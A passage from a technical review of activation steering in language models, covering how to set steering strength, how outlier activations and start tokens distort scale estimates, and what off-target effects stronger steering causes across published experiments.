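A different method looks for the weakest push that achieves a target. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, trained a linear probe to detect a concept in the activations at each layer. The probe computes a score g = w · h + b and converts it into a probability. Steering along w/‖w‖ with strength α raises the score by exactly α‖w‖, so the smallest strength that reaches a target probability p₀ is

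α = max( 0, (log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − g) / ‖w‖ )

Suppose ‖w‖ = 2 and the probe gives the concept a probability of 10 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent takes α = 2.2, and raising it to 99.99 per cent takes α = 5.7. An activation that already meets the target stays as it is.

Gao and colleagues aimed for a probe probability of 99.99 per cent when adding a concept and 0.01 per cent when removing one. They reached the target every time, as expected, because the formula solves for the same probability that they used to measure success. The median strength was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the data set and direction, but the largest was 249. They warn that reaching the target probability doesn't guarantee good text. In a separate test of 300 outputs, a language-model judge rated the sentiment as stronger with their probe than with a rival one, and the quality as similar, but both probes used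 the same rule for strength.

Strictly speaking, this method measures the activation rather than the model's output. Its unit is 1/‖w‖, the distance that changes the probe's log-odds by one, and this distance depends on the probe's training. When a probe can separate the training examples perfectly, ordinary logistic regression increases ‖w‖ without limit, so the required α shrinks towards zero. Gao and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large weights, but they choose the penalty by classification accuracy. Two penalties could produce equally accurate probes with very different values of ‖w‖, and therefore different steering strengths for the same target.

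### FishBack and the geometry of the output

In *FishBack* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues use the output to choose the direction of a step as well as its length. A small step δ at an intermediate layer changes the final activation by Jδ, where J is the matrix of slopes through the remaining layers. The KL divergence is then approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

where H is the covariance of the vectors that turn the final activation into logits, weighted by the current token probabilities. G plays a role here like that of the covariance matrix Σ in the standard deviation of a projection, but it measures how sensitive the output is to a direction, not how much the activations vary along it. Along a unit direction u, the step that produces a divergence of ε is about √(2ε / uᵀGu).

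The method looks for the step that changes the target concept by a fixed amount ρ at the lowest total divergence. If q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, the solution is

δ = ρ · G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

where G⁺ is the generalised inverse of G. For a small example, let G have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. The shortest step that works is (0.5, 0.5), with a divergence of 12.6. FishBack's solution is about (0.01, 0.99), which is 40 per cent longer but has a divergence of only 0.5, because it avoids the sensitive coordinate.

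Real models are at least as lopsided. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that influenced the next token ranged from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11, out of 768. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the number was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096.

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". In each test they took up to 30 steps, recomputing the direction as they went, and then found the exact point where the new form reached 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the two forms' combined probability. They steered with rival methods to the same targets and compared the off-target divergence, the KL divergence among all tokens outside the verb pairs. To ensure steady progress, they fixed the share of each step that pointed along q, so the direction they applied was not exactly the formula's solution.

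The table gives the median off-target divergence of each method as a multiple of FishBack's. Results for the larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition (one prompt pair) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
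| ReFT (a trained intervention) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (a fitted linear map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row gives the best estimate of what the output-based geometry adds, because only G differs. The benefit on GPT-2 Small is modest, so the ratio of 6.52 must mostly reflect a poor steering vector. That ratio also excludes the many cases in which Activation Addition never reached the target. At layer 3, it reached the target in only 13 per cent of cases.

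The advantage largely disappeared in the deep layers of the larger models. In Llama-3-8B, only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant at layer 24, compared with 15 of 17 in the early layers. In Qwen3-8B, only 2 of 18 were significant at layer 27, compared with 15 of 18 in the early layers. Wang and colleagues explain that G is less lopsided in those deep layers, so correcting for it helps less. In GPT-2 Small, where G stays very lopsided throughout, all 18 comparisons were significant at the deepest layer tested. The layers with few significant results are about three-quarters of the way through the network, close to where Wu and colleagues found that steering worked best, so the correction may matter least where some experimenters would want to steer.

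FishBack is better evidence for choosing a direction by the model's output than for any particular unit of strength. But its targets illustrate what an output-based unit could look like. A target of giving a verb form 70 per cent of the probability means the same thing in any model, although the experimenter can define such a target only for a concept that appears in the next token.

### Adapting strength to each input

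If the best α depends on the prompt, a single value will be too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, adjust the strength at every token. They train a classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text. Its output, a number k between 0 and 1, then multiplies the intervention:

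h′ = h + k · αv

A token with k = 0.9 is steered at nearly full strength, and one with k = 0.05 is barely steered. Scaling the steering by k gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving ability than steering every token equally. But the classifier sets only the relative strength, so someone still has to choose α.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* adjusts the steering strength in two ways. It steers less when an activation already points towards the desired behaviour. It also reduces the strength, eventually to zero, as prompts become less like the examples used to build the vector. Without this second adjustment, an unfamiliar prompt whose activation happens to point away from the desired behaviour could be steered strongly without support from the data.

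Other methods test several strengths on the input itself. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) draws candidate strengths from a normal distribution and evaluates each by how much it changes the difference between logits. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) instead varies the number of steered layers. Its method rescales attention keys, and the scaling factor acted almost like an on/off switch, whereas adding layers one at a time increased the effect smoothly.

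### Cost and dependence on prompts

Measuring the output takes more computation than measuring the activations, but how much more varies widely by method. Azizi and colleagues' formula takes a few seconds once per steering vector. Zhao and colleagues' search took about 130 milliseconds, twice as long as processing an ordinary prompt. FishBack requires roughly 280 partial passes through an 8-billion-parameter model before its first step, and the Llama experiments averaged 86 seconds of GPU time per case. The extra computation is therefore a serious objection to FishBack in everyday use, but not to a KL limit calibrated in advance.

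A more basic difficulty is that output measures have extreme values too. In the two-token example, the same change in logits produced 25 times less divergence when the model gave its answer 99 per cent probability, so a KL limit would allow a step about five times longer there. A strength calibrated on prompts with obvious continuations could be far too high for prompts where no continuation is clearly most likely. An experimenter who wants one strength for all prompts must again choose between a mean, a median and a low percentile of many different limits.

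### Next-token measures and long-run behaviour

A KL limit on the next token can also miss changes that build up over a long answer. Entesari and colleagues write the divergence of a whole answer as a sum over its tokens:

KL(answer) = Σₜ E[ KL at token t ]

The expectation E is over text that the steered model has already written. Steering an early token changes the context for every later one, and a test on unsteered text doesn't measure this effect. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for small steps and answers of fixed length, leaving this effect out makes little difference to the gradient they use to limit divergence. The proof does not guarantee this for large steps. Even a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens.

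An average can also hide a decisive change at a single token. If steering raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 95 per cent at one token and leaves the other 499 unchanged, the KL divergence is 0.83 at that token but only 0.0017 on average. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Entesari and colleagues put the steered one first, which would give 0.49 at the same token. A published KL threshold is therefore incomplete without the order of the distributions and the tokens included.

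### The starting scale of a search

Most of these methods still need a range of strengths to search. Zhao and colleagues start from a list of candidates, and Wang and colleagues set each method's step size by a line search. The plots in the experiments on the theory of steering strength went up to α = 200 for raw steering vectors and 2,000 for vectors rescaled to length 1. A badly scaled range can miss most of the useful settings, as with PRISM's grid on the contaminated calibration set, so the choice of units still matters.

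This objection is strong against a short, fixed grid but weak against an adaptive search. An experimenter can start with a tiny step, double it until the output passes the limit, and then narrow the last interval. Twenty doublings from 0.01 reach about 10,000. If outliers inflated the starting unit thirtyfold, the search needs only about five extra halvings to correct this. Azizi and colleagues' formula avoids the problem because it derives the scale from the slope of the logits and needs no estimate of how widely the activations vary.

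## Whether outliers distort the measured scale

Outliers inflate the standard deviation along a steering vector only if the vector has some weight on the outlier and the calibration set mixes tokens that have the outlier with tokens that don't. A vector can easily have such weight by accident, but calibration sets often lack this mix because many researchers measure only the last token of each prompt.

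### How an outlier coordinate reaches the projection

If the coordinates of the activations are uncorrelated, the variance of the projection onto a unit direction u is a weighted sum of their variances:

σ² = u₁²σ₁² + u₂²σ₂² + … + u_d²σ_d²

Coordinate i therefore supplies this share of the variance:

sᵢ = uᵢ²σᵢ² / σ²

Suppose there are 4,096 coordinates, one with a spread of 300 and the rest with a spread of 1. This is a realistic size. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B, 2,622, would give its coordinate a spread of about 260 if it occurred on one token in a hundred. In a random direction the average value of uᵢ² is 1/4,096, so

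σ² ≈ (300² + 4,095) / 4,096 ≈ 23.0

The single outlier coordinate supplies about 96 per cent of the variance and raises the standard deviation, σ, from 1 to about 4.8. A step of 2σ would therefore move an ordinary token by almost ten times the standard deviation measured without the outlier.

The result depends heavily on the steering vector's weight at that coordinate.

| Weight on the outlier coordinate | σ of the projection | Share of variance from the outlier |
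|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 8% |
| 0.0033 (1/300) | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.0156 (1/64, typical of a random direction) | 4.8 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 99.9% |

An outlier coordinate has almost no effect on the measured scale if the vector's weight there is close to zero. The weight must be very small, though, because even a fifth of the typical weight is enough for the outlier to supply half of the variance.

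In this example, σ also varies between random directions, from about 1.2 to 7.8 across the middle 80 per cent of them. Two random control vectors applied at "2σ" could therefore have very different step lengths.

Outlier coordinates are often correlated, because massive activations tend to occur together on the same token. Suppose a second coordinate also has a spread of 300, and the steering vector has a weight of 1/64 on each of the two. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, σ is 6.7. If they rise and fall together, σ is 9.4. If one falls exactly as the other rises, their contributions cancel and σ returns to 1. Checking the vector's weights one at a time can therefore give the wrong σ, so it is safer to compute the projections.

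### How a steering vector acquires weight on an outlier

Massive activations largely cancel when the two prompts in a pair are nearly identical, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, but looser comparisons are riskier. Suppose an experimenter averages 256 randomly chosen tokens from texts that show a behaviour, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts. The sampling error at the coordinate with a spread of 300 is about 300 · √(2/256), or 26.5, while the other 4,095 coordinates together have an error of about 5.7. If the true difference has a length of 10 and lies in those other coordinates, the resulting vector would point mostly along the outlier coordinate by chance. Its σ would be close to 300, but a robust unit of strength would not fix the problem, because the vector would be useless at any strength.

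A few examples can also dominate an average when the differences between paired activations vary in length. If 5 of 100 differences are ten times as long as the others, they account for about a third of the total length. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found this problem in Gemma 3 27B and tried rescaling every difference to length 1 before averaging. This made steering more effective for 12 of 20 concepts, and no concept lost more than one point. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few differences were roughly ten times as long as the rest. Rescaling did not help with Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, whose differences were more uniform in length.

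### Constant offsets

A coordinate that is enormous but constant lengthens the activation without widening the spread. Writing μ for the average activation, we can split any projection into two parts:

u · h = u · μ + u · (h − μ)

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second contributes to the standard deviation.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used this split to explain why many sparse-autoencoder features never activate. They measured the size of the offset relative to the spread as

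γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is here the list of standard deviations of the separate coordinates. An offset makes a typical activation about √(1 + γ²) times as long as it would otherwise be, so γ also shows how far length and standard deviation diverge as units of strength. With 4,096 coordinates, a step of 10 per cent of the activation's length equals 6.4 standard deviations of a random projection when γ = 0 and 9.1 when γ = 1. When γ = 15, it equals about 96.

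Values of γ near 15 occurred in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, and in some layers of the protein model ESM3. In GPT-2, γ was below 1 in the layer that Simon and colleagues used as their main example. Large constant offsets may therefore be less of a concern when steering a language model, although γ can differ greatly between layers of the same model.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that the amplified token is highly consistent across inputs. In a sample of only start tokens, the massive activation therefore mostly shifts the mean and adds little spread. It adds much spread only when start tokens are pooled with ordinary ones.

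### Whether heavy tails survive projection

A projection adds up thousands of coordinates, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. One might therefore expect heavy tails in the separate coordinates to disappear. For independent coordinates, the excess kurtosis of the projection (kurtosis minus 3) is

excess kurtosis of projection = Σ sᵢ² · (excess kurtosis of coordinate i)

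If all 4,096 coordinates have the same spread and an excess kurtosis of 1, a random projection has an excess kurtosis of less than 0.001.

Simon and colleagues found that heavy tails survive random projection. In protein models, the kurtosis of the coordinates predicted the kurtosis of random projections with a correlation of 0.97. They also compared two layers of ESM3 using 100,000 samples. In a normal sample of that size, the largest value should be about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. Along one random direction, the largest value was 4.5 standard deviations out at layer 8, where excess kurtosis was near zero, and 8.3 at layer 29, where excess kurtosis was 1.11. The median over 5,000 random directions at layer 29 was 8.0, so the first direction was not unusual.

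The independence formula cannot produce this result if many coordinates contribute similar amounts. The result requires extreme values that either fall on the same tokens across many coordinates or come from a few coordinates that dominate the variance. Language models have both patterns, so the mechanism very probably applies to them.

The figure of 0.97 applies less well to models with extreme outliers. It describes how closely the two kurtosis values track each other in models with mild tails, such as ESM3, whose excess kurtosis was no higher than about 1.4 at most layers. A value of 3,000 on one token in a hundred gives its coordinate an excess kurtosis of about 95. The formula then gives the projection an excess kurtosis of about 87 if the steering vector has a typical weight on that coordinate, but about 0.6 if the weight is 0.001. For outliers this concentrated, the projection's kurtosis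 depends much more on the particular steering vector than on the layer's average kurtosis.

Simon and colleagues used the kurtosis of the coordinates as a proxy, which saved them from sampling thousands of random directions. An experimenter with one steering vector also doesn't need this proxy, because they can directly calculate the kurtosis of the activations' projections onto that vector.

Other measurements by Simon and colleagues suggest that differences in the length of token vectors are a bigger problem in language models than in protein models. Long vectors inflate the spread more than the mean, which lowers γ. When they first rescaled every token vector to the same length, γ rose by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of the language model GPT-2 and 4.3 in ModernBERT-Large, also a language model, but only 1.1 in the protein model ESM3.

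### One long token in the calibration set

If a prompt has 99 tokens with activations of length 64 and a start token with an activation of length 8,000, the median length is 64, the mean is 143 and the root mean square is about 803. A step set to 10 per cent of the median, mean or root mean square is therefore 10, 22 or 125 per cent of the length of an ordinary token's activation.

Outliers distort the standard deviation as much as they distort the root mean square. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so that ordinary tokens have a spread of about 1 along a random direction. The start token's projection will typically be around 8,000/64, or 125, positive or negative. This value alone raises σ from 1 to about 12.5, and the root mean square exceeds 64 by the same factor.

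Longer prompts dilute the start token, but slowly.

| Tokens in the prompt | Median length | Mean length | Root-mean-square length | Typical σ along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | 461 | 1,790 | 27 |
| 100 | 64 | 143 | 803 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 72 | 261 | 4.1 |

For a 1,000-token prompt, the mean is nearly right, but σ is still four times too large. The error in σ shrinks only with the square root of the prompt's length. Two experimenters who use the same model and steering vector could therefore get scales that differ severalfold if one calibrates on short questions and the other on long documents.

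*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. If M is the squared length of the start token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then some direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. That fraction is 99.4 per cent in the 100-token example, so nearly all the variation in the sample lies along the start token's direction.

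An experimenter can therefore compute the cosine c between the steering vector and the start token's activation, which is simpler than inspecting individual coordinates. In the same example, σ is approximately √(1 + (796c)²), so a cosine of 0.001 gives a σ of about 1.3, and a cosine of 0.1 gives about 80. Correlations between outlier coordinates are no longer a problem, because the cosine already accounts for them.

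The example is not extreme. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 mathematics problems and found that the length of the start token's activation vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and stayed high through the layers where steering is usually applied.

They also deleted the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token in Llama 3 8B. The start token's activation was then at most twice as long as those of other tokens, instead of the usual hundred times or more, and the activations no longer collapsed towards a single direction. This is good evidence that the start token causes the lopsided variance.

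### How much lengths vary by token position

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much activation lengths vary in the seven models they steered, using ten collections of text ranging from news to computer code. They report the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. The last column below is calculated from their figures for all prompt tokens and shows roughly how far the root mean square exceeds the mean. The ratio of the two is √(1 + CV²).

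| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Root mean square / mean, all prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% | 2.4 |
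| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% | 1.4 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, much of the difference between the first two columns comes from the first position, where activations are disproportionately long. Lengths vary less after the first few tokens. The hypothetical prompt with one token of length 8,000 has a coefficient of variation of 551 per cent, not far above the figure for Qwen2.5 7B.

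The choice of tokens has a much larger effect on the measured scale than the choice of average. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the mean and the root mean square differ by 0.3 per cent at the last prompt token and by about 70 per cent over all prompt tokens.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports similarly steady activation lengths at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. The coefficient of variation was between 2.5 and 7.3 per cent in its four main models. It never exceeded 14.6 per cent at any layer from layer 3 onwards in any of eight models.

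The Gemma results are harder to interpret. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma 2 9B varies so much because it normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. But Gemma 2 2B has the same design, and in the other study it varied by at most 12.8 per cent from layer 3 onwards. Subject matter does not explain the difference either, because Gemma 2 9B varied by 51 per cent even on TruthfulQA, the source of the other study's questions. One study used the last token of a prompt and the other used the last token of an answer, which may explain part of the gap.

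Steady lengths rule out the worst kind of contamination, in which one token's activation is a hundred times as long as the rest. Projections could still be heavy-tailed, because vectors of equal length can point in very different directions, and neither study measured the kurtosis of projections onto its steering vectors. The evidence that outliers don't distort σ at the last token is therefore strong for start-token artefacts but incomplete for heavy tails in general.

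### A scale measured on the wrong tokens

The choice of tokens distorted the scale that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They steered Qwen3-1.7B at layer 20 by adding up to 1,000 times a unit vector to the activation at every token of the prompt and the answer. To choose that range, they averaged the activation length over all the tokens of six prompts, including the chat template (the fixed tokens that mark who is speaking). The average was 1,577, so the largest step looked like 63 per cent of an activation's length.

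A perpendicular step of that size should make an activation √(1 + 0.63²), or 1.18, times as long, but the measured factor was 1.57. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to activations being shorter while the model generates its answer, when their length averages about 840. A step of 1,000 would then be 119 per cent of that average, and the expected factor would be 1.56.

This explanation has a gap, because the factor of 1.57 is an average over prompt tokens, not generated ones. A better explanation is that most prompt tokens also have activations about 840 long, and a few very long activations raised the average. For example, 19 activations of length 840 and one of length 15,580 have a mean length of 1,577. A step of 1,000 would lengthen them by an average factor of 1.53, since the long one barely changes and counts for only one twentieth of the average.

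Under either explanation, the scale was almost twice what it should have been for a typical token. The measured cosine between steered and unsteered activations was 0.64, which is an angle of 50 degrees, compared with the 32 degrees expected from the average length.

Outliers also seem to have inflated the average activation length in the Llama 3.1 8B experiment. That average was 35, so a step of length 17.9 in a random direction should have lengthened activations by a factor of 1.12. The measured factor was 1.74, which implies a typical length of about 13.

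The error did not undermine Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's comparisons between steering vectors, because they measured the actual change in length and angle and used those measurements to match their random controls. Someone who copied only the rule "up to 63 per cent of the average length" would not be protected from the error in this way.

### Leaving out start tokens or using a robust estimator

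The simplest remedy is to measure the scale on the kind of token the experiment will steer, which for steering during generation means generated tokens. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the lengths of these tokens' activation vectors vary by 11 to 16 per cent, so the mean and the root mean square agree to within about 1 per cent.

PRISM uses the last prompt token, which is a convenient but imperfect substitute. In a chat prompt, this token is normally the same piece of template every time, so its activations may vary less than those of the tokens the model generates. The lengths in the table above fit this, since they vary more for generated tokens in every model except Gemma.

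If the calibration set has to include whole prompts, the experimenter should remove the first token by position, not just a special start marker, because some models don't use one. The lack of a marker may explain a pattern in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which measured activations at chosen words in complete sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions explained 90 to 95 per cent of the variance, and this concentration coincided with outlier dimensions. The variance was more evenly spread in Llama and Gemma. The tokenisers of the first three models add no start marker by default, so a chosen word at the beginning of a sentence would have been the first token and would have carried the massive activation. Llama and Gemma put a marker there instead.

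Template tokens are worth removing for a different reason. Those that precede the user's text have identical activations in every prompt, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If each prompt has 12 such tokens and 8 tokens from the user, 60 per cent of the sample is the same 12 vectors repeated, no matter how many prompts the experimenter collects. The MAD would then mostly describe the template, because a robust estimator reflects the majority of the sample, even if that majority is irrelevant.

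The main argument for choosing the tokens first is that a robust estimator measures how widely most of the sample varies, regardless of which tokens the experimenter intends to steer.

However, exclusion only works for outliers whose positions are known, and in some models punctuation and common words carry them too. Outliers can also occur in generated text. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, activation lengths varied by 89.6 per cent during unconstrained generation, so removing the prompt would not have been enough. In cases like these, the MAD or trimming with a generous cut-off is the better choice.

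Combining the two remedies takes little computation. After removing the first token and the template, an experimenter can compute both the standard deviation and the MAD of the remaining projections. For 1,000 independent values from a normal distribution, the two should usually agree to within about 10 per cent. If the standard deviation is several times larger, something other than the start token is inflating it, and the experimenter can look up the tokens with the largest projections. If the two agree, the experimenter has little reason to abandon the standard deviation.

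Neither remedy helps when ordinary tokens themselves differ in length, as they appear to in Gemma 2 9B. No single number describes such a layer well, so making the step proportional to each token's own length has its clearest advantage here.

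## Whether excess strength causes off-target effects

Experiments provide good evidence that stronger steering usually does more damage to a model, and that two vectors applied at the same strength can do very different amounts of damage. None of the studies below tests whether a badly chosen unit of strength caused the damage, which would require changing the unit while keeping the vector, the layer and the multiplier α fixed.

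If off-target effects occur because an inflated standard deviation makes every step thirty times too long, replacing it with a robust estimator will prevent most of them. A different estimator will not help if the effects come from the vector's direction.

### Capability budgets

A capability budget is the largest loss of general ability that an experimenter will accept in exchange for a change in behaviour. Raj set budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The experiment covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each steered in both directions, which makes 56 cases. The procedure for each case was:

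1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, ignoring ability.
2. At that layer, try strengths up to 2 in steps of 0.5, and discard any whose loss of accuracy might exceed the budget on any benchmark. The test uses the lower confidence bound on the change, not the average.
3. Fix the remaining strength with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if nothing else qualifies.
4. Repeat the measurements on new questions. A setting survives if the behaviour still moves the right way and all three benchmarks stay within the budget.

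| Budget (points) | Non-zero settings | Behaviour held up | Ability held up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | not given | not given | 43 (76.8%) |

The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the selection data (0.125 in probability) as on new data (0.124). At the 1-point budget, almost all failures came from loss of ability.

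The 1-point result partly reflects the limited number of questions. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 6 per cent of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy is unchanged, but the lower confidence bound on the change is more than one point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that such sampling error may partly explain the low survival rate. Sampling error matters much less at 3 points, where about a quarter of the settings still failed.

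Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two abilities that the budget did not cover. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia text, rose by an average of 6.6 per cent. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. One likely reason for the large average fall is that a worked solution can go wrong at any step, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one good decision.

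These extra tests also provide the most direct evidence in the study that damage increases with strength. Across the 56 cases, relative strength (the step as a fraction of average activation length) had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in prediction error and 0.57 with the loss in mathematics. The cases differ in model and behaviour as well as strength, but the correlation with prediction error was positive within every model, ranging from 0.56 to 0.91.

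### Trait expression and coherence

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using steering coefficients from 1 to 20 to vary the strength. The targets included personality traits, writing styles, pirates and public figures. A language-model judge scored each answer for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

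The trait scores rose at low coefficients, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start, even while the trait scores were rising, and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, continued to benefit from stronger steering.

Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88 when the researchers asked the model to adopt the behaviour. The comparison understates how well steering can work if the average includes the strongest settings, which nobody would choose.

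Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, and concluded that more data permits more aggressive steering. But they report that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the sample grew. If the vectors became shorter, they would have needed a higher coefficient to move the activations the same distance, which could explain part of the result.

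### Side effects in fluent text

Steering can cause damage before the text breaks down. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a list of 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each vector, they first found the widest range of strengths that produced no degenerate text. They then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, and fitted a straight line to each behaviour's score as a function of strength.

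Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and steering for the detection of harmful intent changed 9. These counts don't compare the vectors at equal strength, because each vector had its own range and a wider range makes effects easier to detect.

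A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. Vectors tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and many other scores changed along with this. Length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the measured effects.

The straight lines fitted well, with only minor curvature, so weaker steering reduces the intended and unwanted effects roughly in proportion. If a step raises the intended behaviour by 1 point and an unwanted one by 0.25, half the step raises them by about 0.5 and 0.125. Prediction error should fall faster, because the theory of steering strength implies that its increase is proportional to the square of a small step. Halving the step would then cut that increase to about a quarter. Weaker steering can therefore recover much of the lost fluency, but it barely changes the size of the side effect relative to the intended one.

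### Equal strength, unequal damage

Steering vectors of equal length at the same layer can differ in how much harm they do, so step length alone does not determine the damage. Yap (2026) provides an example in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B along directions for five traits while it worked as an agent with tools such as web search. The share of tasks in which the model made no tool call served as a rough sign of breakdown, and was 38 per cent without steering.

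At layer 22, the autonomy vector caused complete breakdown at α = 5, a step of about 53. At layer 21, the step for the vector for eagerness to use tools was about 72, yet the model still made tool calls in 74 per cent of tasks. Activations in neighbouring layers are usually similar in size, so the longer step was probably also larger relative to the activations. However, 88 per cent of those tool calls were web searches, so the fact that the model kept making calls doesn't show that it was behaving well.

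The vectors for tool use and risk-taking, both at the same layer, make an even closer comparison. Their lengths were 23.8 and 22.5, and classifiers based on the two directions were almost equally accurate. The tool-use vector increased useful tool calls, but the risk-taking vector suppressed requests for help without replacing them with any other action.

A step along the tool-use vector of 12.8 times the root mean square of the activations left the output coherent, while a step of 10.2 times the root mean square along the vector for deference to the user caused complete breakdown. These vectors acted at layers 21 and 15 respectively, so the difference could come from depth as well as direction. If Yap took the root mean square over coordinates, as RMSNorm does, then in a model with 2,048 coordinates the two steps are only about 28 and 23 per cent of the activation's length.

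Raj set every steering step to 20 per cent of the average activation length and measured how steering for one behaviour changed the probability of another. The average change was 0.036 about two-fifths of the way through the network, and 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths. The cosine similarity between two vectors only weakly predicted the effect of one on the other's behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

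Cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly partly because, according to Ong and colleagues, it is symmetric and side effects are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

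### Sharp directions

The most controlled evidence that direction matters comes from changing a vector while keeping its length almost constant. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the directions in which a small change to the steering vector has the largest effect on the model's next token. They computed the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, along different directions in activation space. They then took an ordinary contrastive vector v and subtracted its component along the 15 sharpest directions:

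v_cleaned = v − Σᵢ (eᵢ · v) eᵢ

where e₁ to e₁₅ are those directions, each of length 1. The component they removed held 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector was less than 3 per cent shorter and had a cosine of at least 0.974 with the original.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the removed component held 2.6 per cent of the squared length, and removing it cut the KL divergence from the unsteered model by a factor of three to four. This could happen if the divergence grows with the square of the step and is 100 times as sensitive in the sharp directions. The sharp part would then contribute 0.026 × 100 = 2.6 and everything else 0.97, so removing the sharp part would reduce the total from 3.6 to 0.97, a factor of 3.7. The measured divergence was about 19, far too large for this approximation to hold exactly, but the example shows why total length is a poor measure of how much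 a steering vector disrupts the model.

The cleaned vectors also steered better in all 25 comparisons on generated text. In Qwen2.5 7B, a vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 78 per cent to 36–44 per cent. After cleaning, it raised the rate to 88–98 per cent.

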